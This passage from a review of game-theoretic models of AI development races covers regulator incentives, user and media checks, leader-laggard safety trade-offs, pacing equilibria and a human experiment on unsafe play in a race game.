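| Always Safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always Unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strict regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a regulator is paid only for catching unsafe companies, so it loses that income if it deters unsafe conduct. At this size, a bounty doesn't cover a strict regulator's costs even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above about 1.67 would cover them, but the income would vanish once companies responded by becoming safe. In the simulations, no regulator invests under bounties, and companies behave as if there were no regulation.

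Under the vigilant incentive, strict regulators earn more than lax ones when companies adjust their conduct to the regulator. Bova and colleagues find that many regulators then become strict and that unsafe conduct falls in the dilemma zone. But if companies are safe regardless of the regulator, a lax regulator earns more than a strict one (first row of the table), so regulators grow complacent and unsafe conduct can return.

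A strict regulator also leaves some room for an unsafe minority. Under the model's payoffs, at a setback risk of 0.4, a lone unsafe company earns 0.56 of the prize per round, while safe companies earn 0.50. This counts an uncaught unsafe winner's prize per round, as in the basic game. The advantage disappears once about 35% of the field is unsafe, because safe companies do well when the regulator catches their rivals. A sizeable unsafe minority could therefore persist without taking over. The simulations can't show this because they record only uniform populations.

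A 60% detection rate would not deter a laggard that can't win safely. Even if a caught laggard always lost, at a setback risk of 0.7 its average payoff would be about 18 per round from the 40% of races in which it wasn't caught, compared with about 1 if it stayed safe. The regulator would still help by slowing it down in most races. But this requires a government that can keep unregulated companies out of its market, and a laggard could develop its system elsewhere.

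Bova and colleagues compare the market of private regulators with a government regulator that always achieves the same detection rate. The government eliminates unsafe conduct throughout the dilemma zone but causes much more over-regulation, whereas private regulators tend to stop investing where they can't deter anyone. The private regulators' advantage shrinks once the model includes harm to the public, and over-regulation becomes a minor concern if that harm is about 20% of the benefit from faster AI. They also suggest that private regulators could enforce voluntary pledges, which would make breaches easier to detect.

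### Users and the media

Customers can punish an unsafe developer by leaving. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with an AI developer and can pay to check whether its product is safe. Users who check stop using an unsafe product after the first round, while those who trust blindly keep using it. An unsafe developer saves the cost of safety, but an institution may penalize it.

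An example with made-up numbers shows how many users must check for a safety norm to hold. Suppose that a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 1 per round, the relationship lasts ten rounds and there is no penalty for unsafe products. A safe developer earns 3 per round. An unsafe one earns 4 from a user who trusts blindly and an average of 0.4 from one who checks. Safety is more profitable if at least 28% of users check. If there is a penalty and it exceeds the cost of safety, the norm resists a lone unsafe developer even if no users check.

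Checking costs money, however, and users who find nothing wrong in a safe market are tempted to stop. Bashir and colleagues find that AI becomes both safe and widely used when penalties exceed the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally. They recommend keeping checks cheap. Their model assumes that each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, which leaves out a firm that behaves well until its users stop checking. It also leaves out any race between developers or prize for winning. A laggard with few customers has little income for users to withhold, and if it is gambling on a breakthrough, it may not care about customers until it has won.

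The media can check developers on users' behalf. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models commentators who either pay to investigate a developer or guess, and some users follow their advice. These users don't buy from a developer that an investigation exposes as unsafe. If commentators guess wrongly with probability p_w and there is no effective regulator, a safe developer earns (1 − p_w) × b_P − c_P from each such user and an unsafe one earns p_w × b_P, where b_P is the income from a sale and c_P is the cost of safety. With b_P = 4 and c_P = 1, the safe developer earns more if fewer than 37.5% of the guesses are wrong.

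Commentators in the model investigate because wrong advice damages their reputation. The model fixes how often their guesses are wrong, but in reality this would depend on how common unsafe developers are. If 95% of developers are safe, a commentator who calls every product safe is right 95% of the time and has little reason to investigate. Commentators would therefore be a poor defence against a small unsafe minority, because they would give all its products good reviews.

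Studies disagree somewhat on whether users should make their trust conditional. Earlier evolutionary work that Balabanova and colleagues build on found that safe development required users to make their trust in developers conditional on effective regulators. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) put language models in the roles of developers, regulators and users, and found that incentives worked when users trusted fully but that conditional trust could undermine cooperation. The results varied with the language model, so they are weak evidence about how people or companies would behave.

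## One-shot models of how a leader responds to a close rival

To model developers that look ahead instead of copying what has worked, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player does as well as it can given the others' choices. Several models of AI races take this approach. Most are one-shot, meaning each developer chooses its level of precaution once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep adjusting their speed.

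These models can show how much of its caution a leader keeps when a rival is close behind, but they can't show whether an unsafe minority would take over a field, because strategies don't spread in them.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known of these models. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

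A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The term suits hostile states better than companies, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets it in commercial terms, in which a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first brings only a modest advantage.

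Suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ and that everyone knows this. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the laggard's own safety must be just below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent between the two when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity, because the laggard would gain by overtaking a leader that took more precautions. If the lead exceeds the enmity, the leader sets its safety at 1.

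With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it already gets 0.2 from letting the leader win. Other values give the following safety levels for the leader:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
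| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The laggard never wins in this model and never builds anything, so it can't cause a disaster itself. It lowers the leader's precautions simply by being close enough to overtake. It plans to be less careful than the leader, but never carries out that plan. A later paper, discussed below, puts the laggard's planned safety at 1 − e times the leader's, or 0.2 in the example. If a disaster happened, it would be at the leading project, and a regulator that punished only unsafe systems would have no case against the laggard.

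The leader also does not cut its safety to the laggard's level. In the example, its safety is still twice the laggard's, because every cut raises its own chance of disaster and it cuts only as much as it must to stay in front. The leader with a head start in the earlier illustration did the same.

Only the runner-up affects the leader here, so distant laggards are harmless. But adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

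### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. They compare the three cases for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
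|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The outcome is safest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then has no particular reason to think that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that a rival is right behind it.

Letting teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own is safer in some cases but not others. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close, however capable they both are. As skill becomes more important, the chance that all the teams are weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close, so secrecy ends up safer.

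This model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a lower score can sometimes win. A decisiveness parameter, m, determines how reliably the higher score wins. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the original model.

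With luck in the model, each side's best choice, if it is below 1, works out as

own safety = (1 − e) × rival's safety + 1 / (m × rival's chance of winning)

Emery-Xu and colleagues don't tabulate the results by size of lead, but their payoffs give the following at an enmity of 0.9 and m = 10:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 50% | 78% |
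| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 34% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 19% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 10% | 9% |

In this example, a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but the laggard's safety stays near 0.2 however far behind it is. This differs from the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that states which know they are behind are often willing to develop safely. The risk still falls, because the laggard seldom wins. When the lead is 1, nearly all the remaining danger comes from the one race in ten that the laggard wins by luck.

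More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning more. At an enmity of 0.9, two evenly matched states would take full precautions when decisiveness (m) is 2, but would choose a safety level of only 0.22 when m is 10. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. In one set of simulations, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was higher.

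The paper's historical cases are mostly illustrations, but one suggests that a leader that wrongly thinks it is behind may behave like a laggard, a possibility the formulas leave out. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is an imperfect fit because it mostly concerns how many missiles each side built, while the model is about precautions.

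Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state captures less of the benefit of its own caution and takes fewer precautions. When neither state knows its capability and both contribute equally to the danger, an enmity of 0.9 reduces safety by 45%, unless safety was already at its maximum. This version seems closer to AI development, where laggards also release systems.

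### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

In both of those models, a comfortable lead is good for safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that it can also be bad for safety. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better, so the model isn't strictly one-shot.

Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and may rise by one level at the end of a period. A state can deploy the most powerful version that its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is therefore less likely to cause a disaster. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A state that reaches level 3 can win with no risk. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but if there is a disaster, both states get −1.

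If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −e/2, where e is enmity. Deploying the weaker version now is better than waiting if e × w is greater than 2d, where w is the chance that this version ends the race, by victory or disaster, and d is the chance that it causes a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, d is 1%. If w is 14%, tied states wait only when enmity is below about 0.14.

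Now suppose that one state is still at level 1. The most advanced version it can build is the one its rival understands well, and deploying it would carry an 11% risk of disaster instead of 1%. If the state is sure to lose otherwise, it gains from deploying when e × w is greater than 11%, which requires an enmity of about 0.8. At that level of enmity, it accepts an 11% chance of a shared disaster for a 3% chance of winning, because losing is nearly as bad as the disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable version with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster.

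The level of enmity therefore determines whether a tie or a gap is riskier. When enmity is very low, nobody deploys early. At moderate levels, tied states deploy early but a laggard holds back, so a tie is riskier. At high levels, the laggard deploys early, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for a range of settings and find it numerically in many others. However, a laggard gives up if its technology is too weak to give it a real chance of winning even by cutting corners, and the overall risk is then often at its lowest.

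The leader may become less careful too, partly because it fears its rival's accidents. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it can deploy a riskier version itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This motive doesn't arise in the other models, and it disappears in a variant of this model where a disaster harms only the state responsible. The laggard in that variant still gambles when enmity is high.

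### When safer technology invites more risk

In the same model, safety research can backfire. Stafford and colleagues consider a case with an enmity of 0.3, in which one state is ahead and a cautious deployment carries a 5% risk of disaster. They then vary the risk of deploying the most powerful version available.

If that risk is above about 20%, both states can settle on waiting, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately. The model's probabilities imply that the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster if the risk per deployment is 21%, and about a 17% chance if it is 16%. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race about four times as dangerous. Even reducing the risk to 5%, the lowest value in this example, would leave the overall chance of disaster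 at about 5%.

This comparison favours the riskier technology, because it assumes that the states coordinate on the safest available equilibrium. The effect is also weaker between bitter rivals, who tend to deploy their most powerful technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they add up to a large one, or make a weaker version safer so that states have a reason to choose it. They don't argue against safety research in general.

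### More competitors, and races that nobody wants to win

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, focus on the number of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

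Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise earns 100 for the firm that builds it and nothing for the others. The winner expects −20 and each loser expects −60. All the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather be the winner than a loser.

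A leader in that position can't make its rivals stop just by withdrawing. In the model, however, a credible commitment to slower development can help, because rivals then slow down too. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has a similar effect. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader ordinarily chooses a safety level of 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.2. If it could bind itself to full precautions before the laggard chose, the laggard would win with a safety level of just under 0.9, and the leader would expect a payoff of about 0.45. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 10%. But the leader has to be willing to lose the race, and at an enmity of 1 the commitment would be worth nothing to it.

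In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always speed up AGI, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms put some of them into precautions. Restricting computing power in such a market could therefore make development more dangerous.

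Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, use a simpler model with no leader or laggard. Two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either one accelerated. A country that doesn't accelerate against one that does has a probability x, below one half, of being first. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays if

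(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the left-hand side is 1.6. At a cost of 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. At a cost of 2, they face a coordination problem like the stag hunt, and mutual restraint is stable if each country expects the other to hold back. In a version where AGI may take many rounds to arrive, restraint is easier to sustain if cautious development earns good returns in the meantime.

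In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, however great the danger. This is because the model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so matching a rival adds none. Even a country with a large lead would match its rival if doing so improved its chances at all. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. If it did, a leader would have a reason to keep some of its precautions, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

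### Why the models disagree about gaps

Armstrong and colleagues find that a close race is the most dangerous kind when capabilities are public, and Emery-Xu and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Stafford and colleagues find that a moderate gap can be worse than a tie if the rivals are hostile and the laggard is fairly capable.

Luck can't be the whole explanation, although it gives a laggard a reason to gamble. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues also allows a laggard to win by luck, yet in the example above the risk of disaster still fell from 78% to 9% as the lead grew. Whether a disaster hurts both sides also doesn't seem to matter much, since Stafford and colleagues get similar results when it doesn't.

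The models differ mainly in what a laggard gains by catching up. In the models by Armstrong and by Emery-Xu and their colleagues, greater capability lets the laggard put more pressure on the leader, who gives up precautions to stay ahead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, greater knowledge also makes the same technology safer to use, reducing the risk from 11% to 1% in the example. A state that has caught up also has a fair chance of winning later with a risk-free version, so it has more reason to wait.

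The better assumption for AI depends on why the laggard is behind. A firm that lacks only computing power may understand safety as well as the leader does, and more chips would mainly make it a closer competitor. A firm that is behind because it understands its systems poorly might become less dangerous as it learned more. Hostility also matters. Commercial rivals are probably not hostile enough to risk a catastrophe that would also destroy their own businesses, but rival states might be.

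The gap between leader and laggard also affects whether they can agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

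## A model of leaders who pause while followers race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike in the one-shot models, the leader can slow down while it is ahead and speed up again later. Under some conditions, it waits while the follower races to catch up.

### The model

Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability rises at that speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, also between 0 and 1. The threshold stands for progress in safety research or the readiness of institutions, and neither firm can affect it. Pacing means moving at speed g, so that capability and the threshold rise at the same rate.

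The danger begins when the more capable firm passes the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and its hazard (the rate at which it occurs) either stays constant or rises with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains exposed until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A_1 whose rival has capability A_2 earns profit at the rate

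e^(αA_1 − βA_2)

α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance at the same speed, and their profits grow at α − β times that speed. They discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β. There is no prize for finishing first and a follower keeps earning, so the model is closer to a long race than a short one.

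### Three levels of hazard

Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace forever, they face no risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current profit. If both race forever, it is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ_eff). The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise as the firms move further above the threshold. Pacing is at least as valuable as racing if

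λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, and the left-hand side is the risk that comes with it.

For example, suppose that g = 0.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3, with time measured in years. Suppose also that the hazard is constant above the threshold, so that it equals the effective hazard. Racing then adds 0.1 to the annual growth rate. At a hazard of 0.1 per year, pacing and racing are each worth five years of current profit. At a hazard of 0.2, pacing is still worth five years of current profit, but racing is worth only 3.3.

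Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which gives three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can keep the firms pacing, because a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

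A low hazard can therefore still be dangerous. At 0.09 per year, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, and ten years of racing would bring a 59% chance of disaster. At 0.11, they could pace with no risk. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.10 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.10. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard rises with distance, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

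### Why a leader may let its rival catch up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, and the leader chooses its best response. Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold and one unit of capability ahead, which is a year's progress at full speed. If the leader paces, the follower gains half a unit per year and catches up after two years. The follower's racing causes no danger in that time because the follower is still below the threshold.

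Waiting does cost the leader money. Its profit shrinks by about 5% a year as its rival catches up, whereas racing would preserve its lead. At a hazard of 0.2, the leader's choices have these values, in years of its current profit:

| Leader's plan | Follower's conduct | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | Races but never catches up | 3.3 |
| Pace throughout | Races until level, then paces | 3.9 |
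| Pace until level, then race | Races throughout | 3.1 |

The leader is willing to wait if it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. If it expects the follower to keep racing, waiting only gives away its lead. A laggard's racing therefore doesn't necessarily end the leader's restraint, but the leader may stop waiting before the laggard catches up if it expects the laggard to keep racing afterward.

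Above the upper cutoff, the leader has reason to slow down even without that assurance. At a hazard of 0.3, racing forever is worth 2.5 to the leader, while pacing for two years and then racing is worth 2.7, because the leader values two years without risk more than its lead.

The size of the lead matters too. In the same example, a leader at the threshold will wait for a follower that is expected to pace once level only if its lead is no larger than this:

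| Hazard per year | Largest lead at which the leader waits |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 0.24 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 or more | Any lead |

This reverses the result of Armstrong and colleagues, where a larger lead let the leader take more precautions and still win. In this model, slowing down means losing the lead altogether. A larger lead takes longer to lose, which delays the period when both firms can grow safely. Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the gap never makes a leader wait if it would otherwise race.

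A leader that is already above the threshold may pause completely until either safety or the follower catches up. If the hazard is near zero just above the threshold and rises with distance from it, the leader may first race a little further, because the extra capability adds little risk at first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader does this and then stops, and the follower catches up before safety does. Both firms then pause until the threshold reaches them, after which they pace together.

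But if safety is too far behind, they never stop. In the running example with a hazard of 0.2, two level firms pause only if they are less than about 0.8 units above the threshold, a distance that safety covers in about 1.6 years. So firms that agree on the danger may still be unable to restrain themselves if they start too late.

### What happens when the firms draw level

Once both firms are level at the threshold, neither can gain a lead by speeding up, because its rival would instantly start racing too. The most the firm that sped up can achieve is joint racing, which is worth no more than pacing if the hazard is above the lower cutoff.

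The follower's habit of racing is therefore also the threat that keeps both firms pacing. This threat works better than matching did in the short race because the response comes without a one-round delay.

A follower that overtakes a paused leader becomes the leader, and it too would lose all its future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this to show that a firm can pause and rely to some extent on its rival's self-interest. When safety advances at more than half the maximum speed of development and the firms discount the future heavily enough (r above α), this guarantees each firm a minimum payoff in every equilibrium and limits the chance of disaster by any given date.

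Firms can still end up racing because each expects the other to. If a firm is level with a rival that is certain to race, slowing down lowers the firm's own profit without reducing the danger, because the rival sets the frontier. Above the upper cutoff, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, but only because a firm with a lead would sometimes slow down.

Under some conditions, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one racing ahead while the other waits. In the example, this is possible at hazards between 0.10 and 0.20. Taking turns moves the frontier above the threshold, so cooperation between the firms doesn't guarantee safety.

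### Hidden capabilities

The threat to race depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing, so it is weaker when new capabilities stay hidden and harmless until deployment. If the lag before deployment is L, a firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of L(1 − g) over its pacing rival. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

With the numbers used above, joint pacing is sustainable only if the lag is below about eight months when the hazard is 0.12, 1.8 years when it is 0.15, and 4.6 years when it is 0.20. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable with any lag, because the danger alone deters a secret sprint. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and hazard level.

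Firms could therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms embed outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, which assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. This would shorten the time a firm could race undetected.

However, the assumption that systems are harmless before deployment is doubtful. The METR report that the paper cites for the gap between internal and public capabilities assesses the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal systems are dangerous, a secret sprint is riskier for the firm attempting it, which should make it less tempting, but it also exposes everyone else to danger before they know about it.

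### How well this fits a careless laggard

Firms in the model choose only their speed, and both face the same safety threshold. A follower that races below the threshold therefore hasn't broken a safety norm in the usual sense. A real laggard could have worse security or less testing as well as weaker capabilities, and its systems could cause a disaster before it took the lead.

If the follower's carelessness added a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, whatever the leader did, it would affect the leader in the same way as a higher discount rate. The cutoffs for pacing would stay at 0.10 and 0.25, but at a frontier hazard of 0.2 the largest lead at which the leader waits would fall from 2.1 to 1.5. The leader could therefore still hold back, but the follower's hazard alone would create a 63% chance of disaster within ten years.

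Both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. A follower that believed the hazard was 0.05 instead of 0.2 would value joint racing at 6.7 years of profit and pacing at 5, so it would have no reason to slow down after catching up. If the leader knew this, it would keep racing unless the hazard was above the upper cutoff. But the firms in the model count only their lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society.

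The model has only two firms, so it has no unsafe minority and no critical share. The same reasoning suggests that leaders in a larger field would need every laggard to slow down on reaching the frontier, because a single firm that continued could push the frontier above the threshold. The leaders could still pace until such a firm caught up, which would take two years if their lead were one unit.

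### When firms can't respond to one another

The pacing equilibrium depends on firms reacting to each other's speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes they cannot. In the model, three identical laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

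The head start matters less than in a winner-takes-all race. With Gan's values, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. The laboratories still race, with each devoting half its computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan assumes the last two figures to set up the model, so they aren't forecasts.

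If a common rule made all three laboratories devote to research the share of computing power that is best for them jointly, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one laboratory adopted that share, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. The two would slow down because each would expect to win more of the prize and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. The restrained laboratory would fall far behind them and achieve about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. Gan adds that rivals can respond differently if the prize is smaller.

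In Gan's model, every laboratory's system adds to the danger, whether or not the laboratory is ahead. If two laboratories followed the common rule and the third still devoted half its computing power to research, Gan's formula would give a 39% chance of catastrophe. A third laboratory that cared only about its own payoff would break the rule, because it would gain by speeding up and the others couldn't respond. It would stop short of half, though, because a much smaller share would already make it the likely winner. Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond to visible leads could change the results, and Fudenberg and Koh's model shows one way this could happen.

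### When the leader fears that its rival is about to deploy

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025; revised 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about shared disasters. In its model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the first to deploy gets a prize V and the other gets little or nothing. If it fails, both lose D.

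Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 200. Deploying first is worth 0.5V − 110 on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −100. Going first is better whenever V, the prize, exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse wouldn't change the 20 threshold, because the expected loss is the same for both players and cancels out.

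The size of the disaster cancels out because Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same risk. If neither deployed, both would avoid the loss, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower may instead slow down after catching up, so the leader's restraint can reduce the danger, and a greater hazard can sustain that restraint.

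In Tan's model, a careless laggard could push a careful leader to deploy first. If the leader believes that its own deployment would succeed with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, going first is worth 0.6V − 90, where V is the value of the prize, and letting the rival go first is worth −100. The leader would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to prevent the more dangerous deployment. This motive grows with the severity of the disaster, and both players may think they are the careful one.

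Tan also argues that monitoring can have opposite effects at different stages of a race. A leader can put safety first while it can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy. But a laggard that learns that the leader is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan doesn't derive this effect formally, but it plausibly limits the case for transparency. Fudenberg and Koh's follower has no such motive, because it keeps earning profits while it is behind. Tan proposes giving the second player a share of the prize to reduce this motive, though in the example above that share would have to be about 48% to prevent premature deployment.

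## The race game played by people and by language models

In the models discussed so far, a developer's payoffs determine how it responds to a reckless rival. Experiments show that people in a similar position don't always choose the option with the highest payoff.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of strangers played a short race online, each acting as a company. In each round, a safe move again advanced a player one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round, whatever the rival did.

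The setback risk rose with the share of rounds in which a player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only winners and tied players could have a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. After each round, the screen showed the players' moves, positions and accumulated risk. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices from the second round onwards.

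Because the players started level, one could get ahead only by acting unsafely more often than the other. The laggard had therefore always been the more careful player up to that point, unlike a reckless laggard that trails because its technology is worse.

### Whether a higher risk made players safer

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict how often they were unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players were unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they were unsafe.

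The first failure is surprising because, when the maximum was 90%, two players who were always safe could expect nearly nine times as much as two who were always unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members were unsafe 64.0% of the time. One figure caption in the paper says that unsafe play was significantly more common at 60% and 90% than at 10%. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the group averages, the signs of the effect sizes and the regression results all show more unsafe play at 10%. The caption's test includes first-round choices, which the averages leave out, but those choices could reverse the result only if first-round unsafe play had been about 70 percentage points lower in the 10% group than in the 60% group.

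Even with the caption corrected, the comparison is weak evidence that risk matters. The 10% group played later than the other two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble.

### Responding to an unsafe rival

When the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns. The patterns they found are exploratory, so they need confirmation in a new experiment.

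The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to be unsafe after their rival had been. In a logistic regression on the odds of an unsafe choice, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For example, if a player who has just been safe has a 50% chance of being unsafe next when the rival was also safe, that chance would be about 65% when the rival was unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse*, whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, repeats the calculation on the public data and gets 0.606. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't replicate the finding, because the participants are the same.

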